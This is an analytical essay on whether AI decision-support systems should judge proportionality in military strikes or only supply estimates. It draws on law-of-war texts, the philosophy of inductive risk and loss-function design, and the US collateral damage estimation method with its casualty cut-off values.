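# Should AI Systems Judge Proportionality or Only Supply the Facts?

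## What a proportionality judgment is and which parts of it are factual

In the law of war, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An army may lawfully bomb an ammunition depot even if it expects people in the next street to die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive. Before each attack, someone has to judge how much harm is likely, how much the attack would gain, and whether the gain justifies the harm. That person is usually a military commander, advised by intelligence officers and lawyers.

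Armed forces now use AI in this work. Decision-support systems, which give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who formally decides, can estimate how many people are inside a building. Some also rank targets or propose strikes. Should these systems supply only the facts, or should they also judge how much harm is acceptable?

The argument for having AI systems supply only the facts is that skill at counting gives no authority to judge what lives are worth. A computer with good data may come closer than a tired officer to the correct number of people in a building, but how many of their lives a depot is worth is a different kind of question. Some lawyers reply that the law requires an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do the counting without making value judgments.

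### The text of the rule

The rule entered treaty law with Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these would be "excessive" when set against the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that it fails.

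The rule also binds states outside the treaty because it is part of customary law, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but Wright (2012), a former US military lawyer, writes in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* that the US regards most of the provisions as binding custom.

Incidental harm is harm to civilians or their property from an attack on a lawful military target. Attacking civilians deliberately breaks a separate rule, and no military gain excuses it. Incidental harm need not be immediate. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a study for the think tank Chatham House, gives the example of a strike on a power station that stops a water purification plant, after which civilians die of disease. In Gillard's view, those deaths count if a reasonable planner would have foreseen them, and so do the deaths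 of civilians whom the enemy uses as involuntary human shields. If the enemy executes people in revenge for the strike, those deaths do not count, because they result from the enemy's conduct rather than the physical effects of the attack. However, the experts who drafted a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on whether knock-on effects count at all.

The military advantage has to be "concrete and direct". Political gains and lowered civilian morale do not qualify. Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which Wright quotes, the advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", and commanders should disregard gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. American policy also allows advantages that may arise in the future, which Wright considers a departure from the prevailing norm.

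A proportionality judgment also depends on how much is counted as one attack. Several states measure the advantage of "the attack considered as a whole". Gillard's example is the Second World War raids on the Pas de Calais, which made sense only because they drew German attention away from the Normandy landing. A planner judging such raids today could count the advantage of the whole landing, but would then have to count all of its civilian harm too.

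"Excessive" is the hardest word in the rule. Gillard reports that the Red Cross proposed "proportionate" in its original draft, and that negotiators replaced it because some states would not accept it. Neither the military manuals nor the Protocol defines "excessive". In 2007, while preparing to deploy to Iraq, Wright asked a panel of experts whether they agreed on its meaning. Their answers included damage that would "shock the conscience", damage that was "clearly unreasonable" and damage that was just "unreasonable". Wright later reviewed the commentaries, scholarship and case law and concluded that nobody can define the term.

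Gillard is less pessimistic and calls proportionality "a wide but not indeterminate standard". Manuals agree that bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, and that hitting an ammunition depot while a farmer ploughs the field beside it would not, but the range between these extremes is very wide. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor declined to bring charges over a NATO airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, reasoning that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to denying the Taliban the fuel and disrupting their regional command.

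The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. This is harder to establish than a breach of the proportionality rule, so a commander can break the rule without committing the crime.

### Precautions before proportionality

Article 57 lists other duties ahead of the proportionality test. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must then choose weapons and methods that avoid incidental harm or at least minimize it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. Gillard says armed forces may take these steps in different orders but may not leave any out.

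A strike can be proportionate and still be unlawful. Suppose a strike at noon would probably kill four civilians, and the same strike at three in the morning would kill none and gain just as much. Striking at noon is unlawful even if four deaths would not be excessive for that target. Proportionality governs the harm that remains after the planners have removed what they feasibly can. Much of what software could do to protect civilians is in those earlier steps, where it can compare times, weapons and angles of attack without anyone having to put a value on a life.

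### The reasonable military commander

Whose sense of "excessive" counts? The most quoted answer comes from a committee that in 2000 advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY, on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the year before. About 500 civilians had died in the campaign. The committee found the principle easy to state and hard to apply, since the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It listed four questions that remain open after one has accepted the rule:

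- What relative values should one give to military advantage and to harm to civilians?
- What belongs in the totals?
- Over what time and what area should one measure?
- How much danger must a commander accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians?

The committee expected different people to give different answers. It did not expect a seasoned combat commander to weigh military gains against civilian harm as a human rights lawyer would. It also did not expect commanders from different countries, with different doctrine and combat experience, to always agree in close cases. It offered no data for this, but researchers have since tested the question experimentally. To resolve such disagreements, the committee said the relative values should be those of the "reasonable military commander". It thought such commanders would often agree that an attack was clearly disproportionate.

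That choice narrows the range of acceptable answers but does not supply a measure. It also settles whose weights have authority, and the standard does not refer to the human rights lawyer's weights, however carefully reasoned they are.

Three years later the tribunal's judges set out their own test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (ICTY, 2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the forces around Sarajevo. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Gillard describes the later substitution of "commander" for "person" as a refinement. The phrase "expected excessive civilian casualties" combines a prediction with an evaluation, and the judgment does not separate them. When the same chamber considered the shelling of a football match, it noted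 a crowd of about 200, with many children and a significant number of soldiers, and found that an attack on it would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It did not explain the weights behind that finding. Gillard argues that the chamber should not have reached the question, because nothing showed that the attackers knew soldiers were there.

The Galić test depends on what could be expected at the time of the attack. In a footnote to the judgment, the judges pointed out that the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, not to what happened. Germany and several other states had declared, when they ratified the Protocol, that nobody should judge a commander with hindsight. The death toll alone therefore does not determine whether an attack was lawful, whether it killed twenty people or none.

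Commanders cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant, however. According to Gillard, they must gather at least the information that is "reasonably available", and they must use any further information they have. The law therefore expects commanders with better tools to know more, and a commander whose software has produced a credible estimate of civilian deaths may not ignore it.

### Where the facts end

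One can divide the judgment into four steps: predict the civilian harm, predict the military effect, weigh them against each other, and reach a verdict.

Predicting civilian harm requires data on who is in and around the target, how the weapon behaves, how the building will fail and what services depend on it. Predicting military effect requires estimating how likely the weapon is to destroy the target and what the enemy could no longer do as a result. Both are forecasts, and with enough strikes one can check how accurate the forecaster is.

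Weighing means deciding how much one kind of harm or benefit counts against another. Later observations can't show that a weight was wrong in the way that a body count can refute a forecast. Gillard discusses several considerations that affect the weight of incidental harm. Destroying homes should weigh more than destroying business premises, because it displaces people. Damage to a water plant matters more if earlier attacks have already damaged the system, and a building's cultural value matters too. Gillard also includes likelihood, so that improbable harm weighs less, although how likely the harm is remains a factual question.

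Several armed forces have formal methods for estimating collateral damage. Gillard notes that these methods do not address whether the harm would be excessive, which "remains a value judgment to be made by the commander". In the same study, Gillard still recommends that armed forces develop methods to help commanders assign weights, and evidently sees room for technical help beyond forecasting, provided that a person makes the final judgment.

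Values also affect the steps that look factual. Under Articles 50 and 52 of the Protocol, an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use. This rule deliberately favors protecting civilians when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a program estimates a 60% chance that a man is a fighter. Even if the estimate is accurate, someone must still decide whether a 40% chance that he is a civilian is enough doubt to protect him, and the Protocol doesn't specify a percentage.

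### One strike and two commanders

An invented case shows how far agreement on the facts can take two people. An enemy ammunition depot occupies the ground floor of an apartment block. Planners have verified the target and picked the weapon and the hour that put the fewest people at risk. They estimate a 30% chance that no civilians die, a 50% chance that four die and a 20% chance that ten die. The expected number of deaths is the average of these outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

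(0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 0 + 2 + 2 = 4

The planners also give the strike an 80% chance of destroying the depot. Commander A and Commander B accept all of these figures. They even agree that the depot is worth 10 points on a common scale, so an 80% chance of destroying it is worth 8.

Commander A counts each expected civilian death as 1 point. Four expected deaths come to 4 points of harm against an advantage of 8, so A concludes that the harm is not excessive. Commander B counts each death as 3 points, which brings the harm to 12, so B finds it excessive. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked any intelligence.

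Better intelligence might still end their argument. If a new count of residents cut the estimate to two deaths, B's total would fall to 6 and both would approve the strike. If it raised the estimate to nine, A's total would be 9 and both would refuse. They would still disagree at any estimate between about 2.7 and 8 deaths, however good the data. This fits the 2000 committee's expectation that reasonable commanders would agree in clear cases and argue over close ones. A purely factual system could therefore move some strikes out of the disputed range.

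No real commander uses such a scale, and Gillard warns that neither side of the comparison allows mathematical precision. *The Practical Guide* writes the rule as an inequality, with expected civilian harm on one side and expected military advantage on the other, but says the two are not directly commensurable. The points in the example only show where the disagreement lies.

The figure of four expected deaths also hides the one-in-five chance of killing ten, since a strike certain to kill exactly four people would have the same average. Somebody who thinks a massacre is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many strikes will want to know that chance. A planner could instead report the most likely outcome (four deaths), the worst one considered (ten) or the chance that anybody dies (70%). All of these describe the same forecast accurately, but they leave different impressions.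 None of them includes injuries or wrecked homes, although the rule covers both.

### Four kinds of output

A system could help with the depot strike in several ways, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which one people mean.

| Output | What it is | In the depot strike |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A description or prediction | "Expected civilian deaths: 4" |
| Flag | A notice that an estimate has crossed a threshold somebody else set | "Above 3 expected deaths: higher approval required" |
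| Recommendation | A proposal or ranking of actions | "Strike this depot before the other two" |
| Verdict | The value judgment itself | "The expected harm is not excessive" |

A flag reflects a value judgment, but a person made that judgment earlier and can be held accountable for it. A commander or a ministry set the threshold of three deaths in the table, and the software only compares the estimated deaths with that threshold. If the threshold had been five, the same estimate would not have raised a flag.

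Recommendations are harder to classify as fact or judgment. Software that proposes the smaller of two bombs, because both would destroy the depot and the smaller one would kill fewer people, doesn't have to weigh lives against military gain. Software that ranks the depot above a less valuable target, where a strike would be expected to kill only one person, does have to weigh them. Its designers may have written down how much weight each gets, or the program may have learned the weights from past decisions, in which case perhaps nobody has ever stated them. Either way, the officer who reads the ranking doesn't see the weights.

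### The positions in dispute

The most restrictive position is that models should only give estimates and a person should weigh them. Its supporters can cite Gillard's remark that excessiveness remains the commander's value judgment. Many of them could also accept flags, as long as an identifiable person had set the thresholds. This arrangement keeps responsibility where the law has traditionally put it, but it requires that the people reading the estimates have the time and willingness to weigh them.

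Others would let models advise but not decide. A recommendation, or even a provisional verdict, might catch something that a commander under pressure had missed, and the commander could always reject it. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when available information contradicts it. If officers approve nearly everything the system proposes, there is little practical difference between advising and deciding. The Red Cross asks for AI systems that enable combatants to make proportionality judgments themselves, which concerns how the system works in use as well as who signs the order.

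A few lawyers see no legal bar to machine verdicts. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law professor Jensen (2020) argues that Article 57 prescribes a particular analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that weapons with autonomous functions may one day perform it as well as people or better. Jensen quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred reading of the law as merely a product of its history. The argument has some force as a reading of the text, which never mentions human judgment, although "those who plan or decide" most naturally means people. But it does not solve the depot problem, because a machine that returns a verdict must give a civilian death some weight, whether 1 point or 3, and permission to run the analysis does not determine that weight.

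The last position is that facts and values can't be cleanly separated, so confining a model to facts is impossible or at least much harder than it sounds. The need to choose between an average and a worst case, and to decide which harms to count, suggests as much. Philosophers add the problem of inductive risk, which is that how much evidence one should demand before reporting that a building is empty depends on how bad a mistake would be. If they are right, a model that gives only estimates still brings somebody's values into the commander's decision, through the part of the work that officers are least likely to question.

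## Can an estimate be free of values? The exchange between Rudner and Jeffrey

The idea that factual reports carry value judgments is older than the software that now produces such reports. The philosopher Richard Rudner defended it in 1953 in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner wrote about scientists, but the argument covers anyone who turns incomplete evidence into a plain statement such as "the building is empty", including the designers of a program that prints such statements. It has four steps:

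1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner took his examples from factory inspection, and Jeffrey (1956) discusses one of this kind in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Inspectors test samples from a lot of polio vaccine and a lot of roller-skate ball bearings, and the results make the two lots equally likely to be good. The inspectors could still sensibly ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a bad lot of vaccine might give children polio. The philosopher Carl Hempel later coined the term inductive risk for the chance of this kind of mistake.

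### How the costs of error set a threshold

A rule that Jeffrey uses in the same paper makes the fourth step exact. Under this rule, a rational person considers each action, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a program has to label a building "occupied" or "empty", and p is the probability that someone is inside. A false positive here means calling an empty building occupied, which may cost the attacker a target. A false negative means calling an occupied building empty, which may kill the people in it. If correct labels cost nothing, then:

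Expected cost of the label "occupied" = (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

Expected cost of the label "empty" = p × cost of a false negative

"Occupied" is the better label when the first figure is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Now take a building with a 20% chance of being occupied, and set the cost of a false positive at 1.

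| | Wrongly calling it empty is nine times as bad | Both mistakes are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10% | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50% |
| Expected cost of "occupied" | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of "empty" | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Label | Occupied | Empty |

The evidence is the same in both columns. The better label depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so one can also work backwards from a label to the ratio it assumes. If the chance that the building is occupied is 20%, "empty" is the better label only if wrongly calling the building empty is less than four times as bad as wrongly calling it occupied. An officer who reads "empty" on a screen is relying on somebody's judgment that it is less than four times as bad, without being told that the label depends on this threshold.

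The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, which implies that one mistake is worse than the other, but it doesn't specify how much worse.

Some people would reject the averaging itself. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as minimax. A planner who followed it would label the building "occupied" even if there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone was inside. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic for general use but conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide both how bad each mistake is and how cautious to be.

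### Jeffrey's answer

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He thought they should instead report how probable each one is and let the people who act on it decide whether that is probable enough.

Jeffrey's main argument concerns who will use the result. A scientist can't tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. Evidence that is good enough for a vet might be too weak for a doctor. If so, accepting or rejecting the statement once for everybody will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, since that is wrong for the monkeys. If the scientist gives the vet and the doctor a probability instead, each can apply their own standard.

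Likewise, a 20% chance that the building is occupied would hardly trouble a quartermaster looking for somewhere to store blankets, but it should trouble someone who plans to bomb it. This argument is probably the best philosophical case for confining AI systems to estimates, because it leaves the threshold for acting to the person who will answer for the strike.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) that some defenders of this reply say assigning a probability merely reflects how confident one is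 and doesn't involve accepting anything.

Jeffrey acknowledged weaknesses in his position. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. He counted Rudner's reply among the most serious difficulties and conceded that these difficulties might defeat his own view, though he thought they could not save Rudner's. The dispute continues, and Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey anew, drawing on theories of rational belief.

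Jeffrey's reply works better for private beliefs than for published numbers. A person can be 20% confident of something without deciding anything, but when a figure of 20% appears on a commander's screen, someone has decided that it was reliable enough to show. How much that decision matters depends on the threshold. If the true probability could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, a planner with a 10% threshold should treat the building as occupied regardless. If the range is 5% to 30%, the error in the estimate might determine whether the strike goes ahead.

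### Judgments made before the final number

Rudner and Jeffrey argued about the last step of an inquiry. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), looked at the earlier steps, using research on whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers. Pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote.

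If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, which could harm public health. Counting them all as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across the doses, but they could recognize the slides from the two higher doses by other signs of liver damage. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 review.

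Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than rats that received none, so some concluded that there is a safe level of exposure. But each group contained only about 50 rats, too few to detect an increase of one case in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe level set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

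On Jeffrey's approach, the pathologists would have given each slide a probability of being cancerous. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), Douglas raises a practical objection to this approach and repeats Rudner's objection of principle. The practical objection is that researchers often don't know their error rates. Studies of disease, for example, rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. A precise probability calculated from such records would be misleading.

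Douglas limits the role of values, however. They can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they are never evidence themselves. Wanting the building to be empty is no reason to believe that it is. The consequences of an error also hardly matter when the chance of making it is tiny.

### Betz's defence of hedged reports

The strongest reply to Douglas, Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), keeps Jeffrey's aim but drops the insistence on probabilities. Betz starts with a concern about democracy. If experts' moral views shape their findings, a handful of experts may set society's goals in place of its legitimate institutions. Similarly, in weapons software, an engineer's view of acceptable risk could replace the commander's without anyone noticing.

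Betz argues that the critics wrongly assume advisers must either assert or deny plain statements. An adviser can instead give a range, run several models, say that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge, or make the result conditional on an assumption. If a statement is still uncertain, the adviser can weaken it until it is as secure as the statement that Africa is larger than Australia. Betz's example is the guidance for writing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution, and suggests a kind of statement for each.

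Douglas had already answered this kind of proposal in a 2009 book that Betz quotes. She wrote that saying some remaining uncertainty is unimportant "is always a moral judgment". Betz responds that everyone relies on well-tested facts all the time, and that a full admission of ignorance is itself well supported.

That is true, but such admissions may not be very useful. A planner can do little with "between zero and forty people are inside," though it is almost certainly correct. Narrowing the range to "between two and six" makes the estimate more useful but also more likely to be wrong. Deciding how far to narrow it means weighing usefulness against the consequences of error, which is Rudner's problem again. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise argues that policy advisors have to make value judgments for practical reasons. A direct reply to Betz, *The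 example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Betz mentions the worry that decision-makers will ignore heavily qualified advice, and says it needs more research.

The conditional report may be the most useful of Betz's suggestions to apply to a targeting system. A screen could show that the building counts as occupied at a 10% threshold and as empty at a 50% threshold, and leave the officer to choose between them. Betz points out that Douglas also favors reports that state their value assumptions, so on this point the two sides would build much the same system.

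### The same choices in machine learning

Machine-learning programs also go beyond their evidence, because they apply patterns found in past examples to new cases. Johnson adapts Rudner's comparison to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but it would need to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

Engineers can also build the seriousness of an error into a program before it produces any output. Training adjusts the program to reduce its score on a loss function, a formula that penalizes each mistake. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by the philosopher Koray Karaca on loss functions that penalize some kinds of error more than others. These unequal penalties can distort a number that looks like a plain probability.

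Take a common loss function called log loss, which normally rewards a program for reporting the true probability. Suppose engineers multiply the penalty for missing an occupied building by nine. The best score for the program to give a building with probability p is now:

9p ÷ (9p + 1 − p)

For the building with a 20% chance of being occupied, that comes to 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or about 69%. If the engineers had instead given false alarms nine times the weight of misses, the same building would score about 3%. Neither figure is the probability that the building is occupied. An officer who read the first system's scores as probabilities and applied a 10% threshold would treat buildings as occupied when the real chance was as low as just over 1%. Testing can expose the distortion, because only about one in five of the buildings scored at 69% would be occupied.

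The same thing happens with predicted deaths. The depot strike has a 30% chance of causing no deaths, a 50% chance of causing four and a 20% chance of causing ten. If a program must give a single number and is penalized in proportion to the size of its error, its best answer is four when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, and ten when the penalty for underestimates is nine times as large.

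Sterkenburg warns against concluding that every design choice is a moral one. In a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits, engineers based the network's structure largely on factual knowledge about recognizing shapes. They measured errors with a formula that suited their training method, which could not work directly with the share of misread digits. The evidence didn't require that formula, but convenience explains the choice better than ethics does. Still, Sterkenburg agrees that such choices are unavoidable and that social and ethical considerations may well affect some of them.

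Johnson considers whether machines could follow Jeffrey's advice better than people, since they might come closer to ideal calculators of probability. She argues that even if they could, most current programs would not be value-free, because people use them to classify cases and automate decisions. Lenders, for example, refuse applicants who score below a cut-off. But her objection is to how people use the programs, and engineers who want to supply only estimates can leave out the classification.

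### What a probability leaves open

It is better to report 20% than "empty" because the commander can then set the threshold. If the engineers use an undistorted loss function and check the results against what later happened, Jeffrey's answer deals with much of Rudner's problem. Adding an honest uncertainty range deals with part of the rest, but someone still has to choose which event the probability refers to.

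"Occupied" could mean that anyone is inside, that a civilian is inside, or that someone will be inside when the bomb lands. A forecast of deaths may stop an hour after the explosion or include people who die months later because the strike destroyed their clinic. Similarly, a formula for allocating donated livers may count only the next five years of a patient's life. A forecast can be perfectly accurate and still leave out harm that the commander should weigh, and giving a wider range for the estimate does not add that harm.

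The choice of data matters too. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) cites research on the political and ethical judgments behind ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures for training image-recognition programs. Sometimes the records don't include what developers need to measure. Johnson notes that developers of criminal risk scores may have to use rearrest as a substitute for reoffending, although arrest records reflect bias against Black people. Similarly, a program that estimated occupancy from mobile phone signals would tend to miss small children, who don't carry phones, and testing it against phone records would not reveal the error.

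Someone must also decide when software has passed enough tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this problem in a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out. The entries scored poorly, but wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could lead governments to waste money on programs that don't work. An army that tests occupancy software has to weigh the same two kinds of mistake. If it approves the software too early, it may kill people the software missed, and if it waits too long, its officers may keep relying on their own, worse estimates.

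## American collateral damage estimates and the casualty cut-off number

The US armed forces have tried for years to do roughly what Jeffrey recommended. Trained analysts estimate how much harm a strike would do to civilians, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. The fullest public description of their method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the government has since released. Analysts still learn the method in a five-day course, whose syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) refers to a July 2024 version of the instruction, which may differ in its details.

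### Five levels of analysis

Military specialists publish tables that list, for each weapon, the distance within which it poses too great a risk to people or buildings. Analysts first draw a circle with that radius around the target and look for civilians and civilian objects inside it. If they find none, they rate the strike "low" and stop. If they find any, they rate it "high" and move to the next level, where they look at the weapon more closely and add restrictions on its use.

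| Level | What analysts do | What counts as "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Look for civilians and protected objects near the target | Less than a 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing outside the radius |
| 2. General analysis | Repeat the check for guided weapons as a class | The same |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Repeat it for a particular weapon and way of delivering it | The same |
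| 4. Refined analysis | Set the fuze to limit the damage, usually by exploding the bomb underground or inside the target | Less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate the number of civilian casualties | An estimate no higher than the casualty cut-off value |

Analysts can also recommend a direction of attack, move the aim point, or take account of walls and trees that would shield people nearby. These steps serve the legal duty to take precautions, but reducing one risk often increases another. Exploding a shell in the air protects people inside buildings but puts anyone outdoors in more danger. Requiring a bomb to arrive from one direction may force the pilot to fly over air defenses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that each added restriction can increase the risk to the mission and to American forces. Someone therefore has to decide how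 much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, even before anyone compares deaths with military advantage. The ICTY committee left that question open in 2000.

At level 5, analysts use tables of population density for different kinds of building, with separate figures for day and night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb would affect 500 square meters of an apartment block. If the table gives 20 people per 1,000 square meters at night, the affected area holds about 10 people. If 40% of them would become casualties, the estimate is 4. With a daytime density of 5 people per 1,000 square meters, the estimate would be 1. Analysts are supposed to replace the table's figures with current intelligence when they have it. When they can't find out who uses a tent, they assume it holds as many people as a poor rural home.

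The ratings "low" and "high" depend on a threshold that somebody chose. If 20 people stood just outside the radius and each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, the expected number of seriously wounded people would be 1.8, and the strike would still be rated "low". The real risk is usually smaller, because the specialists allow for aiming errors and round the distances up. Still, choosing 10% instead of 2% is a judgment about acceptable risk, and other people make it before a commander sees the rating. The Joint Chiefs themselves describe the probability of harm inside the radius as "unacceptable".

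### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts do not count secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give exploding weapons caches and fuel tanks as examples. An estimate for the ammunition depot under the apartment block would therefore include harm from the bomb but not from the ammunition, which could be the greater danger to the residents.

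Planners also leave out of the estimate passing cars and pedestrians they can't reasonably predict, and they assume weapons will work as intended. The Joint Chiefs report that debris thrown by a blast has been a significant danger to civilians in real operations, but that nobody has worked out its effects for the tables. Tank guns and many aircraft guns don't require an estimate. When time is short, aircrew or soldiers near the target can make a quicker "field" estimate and report it by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method.

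The estimates cover little longer-term harm, although specialists do model toxic chemical clouds and floods from damaged dams. If a strike would unavoidably damage a civilian power line and endanger nothing else, analysts rate it "5 Low", whether the line supplies a cinema or a hospital. Gillard would count deaths from the loss of power if a reasonable planner should have foreseen them. A commander who wants to include those deaths has to learn about them from something other than the estimate.

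The largest gap may be in the first step, where analysts have to establish that the target is what planners think it is. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If a house contains a family instead of the fighters planners expected, an estimate of zero civilian casualties will be wrong even if every figure in the tables is right.

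### The casualty cut-off value

The last step in the method sends some strikes to a higher authority. Adams (2017) defines the casualty cut-off value, or NCV, as the maximum number of possible civilian and noncombatant casualties within a decision-maker's authority, though people usually discuss it as a number of deaths. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike whose estimate exceeded the cut-off became "5-High", and the target then counted as "sensitive" and went through a separate approval process. The president or the secretary of defense could set the number for an operation. If neither did, the regional commander could.

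Reported cut-offs varied widely. In some operations the cut-off was zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. It was reportedly thirty in the Iraq war that began in 2003 and in the effort to target Osama bin Laden. During the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it varied with the type of target and the population density around it. The depot strike, with an estimate of four deaths, would have required senior approval under a cut-off of zero, but a local commander could have approved it under a cut-off of thirty. If officers applied the cut-off only to the average, the one-in-five chance of ten deaths would not affect who had to approve the strike.

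The cut-off worked as a flag, but analysts had some control over whether a strike's estimate fell above or below it. They could base the calculation on the building nearest the target or on the weakest one nearby, which might give a higher estimate. They were supposed to use whichever method best reflected the situation and tell the commander what they had assumed. If the two methods gave estimates of two and four and the cut-off was three, that technical choice would determine who had to approve the strike.

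The Pentagon had removed the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, reportedly because it considered the number ineffective. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, a general who later became defense secretary, had been known for giving leeway to commanders who wanted to strike but were limited by the cut-off.

### Corn and Dorsey on what the number does

The law professor Geoffrey Corn defends the cut-off as a way to send difficult decisions up the chain of command. In his view, it never defined how many civilian deaths were lawful. A strike expected to kill two civilians could be excessive if the target was trivial, and one expected to kill forty could be lawful if the target was important enough. The text of the instruction supports Corn, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff say in it that the method can include policy limits stricter than the law and that nothing in it changes a commander's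 legal obligations.

The law requires a fresh judgment for each attack. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a paper for an international commission on military AI, argues that a fixed cut-off encourages commanders to replace that judgment with arithmetic and then approve the result. The psychological worry is anchoring, the tendency of a number seen early to pull later judgments toward it. After months of working under a cut-off of thirty, an officer may come to see twelve deaths as well within the limit, even though nobody has decided that twelve deaths are acceptable for this target.

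Corn is right about what the number meant, but officers can know that a limit is only procedural and still be influenced by it. The instruction makes the confusion easier because it lists five basic questions to answer before any attack, and the last one covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision has to go to a higher level. The cut-off settles the second issue. The method has no procedure for settling the first, so a hurried officer might take "no higher approval needed" as an answer to both.

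Anchoring can also make officers more cautious. A cut-off of zero marks any expected death as unusual and in need of explanation. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable casualties. Much of Dorsey's concern applies to high cut-offs, which would prompt few second looks because few strikes would exceed them.

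Strike records could help settle how much the cut-off number influenced people. If analysts or commanders were working toward the limit, unusually many estimates should fall just below it, and those estimates should shift whenever the limit changed. Without such evidence, it is plausible but not established that the cut-off anchored their judgments.

Dropping the cut-off number removes the anchor, but also a clear signal that a strike needs review. Governments can weaken review in other ways too. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force.

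### Quantification from Vietnam to targeting software

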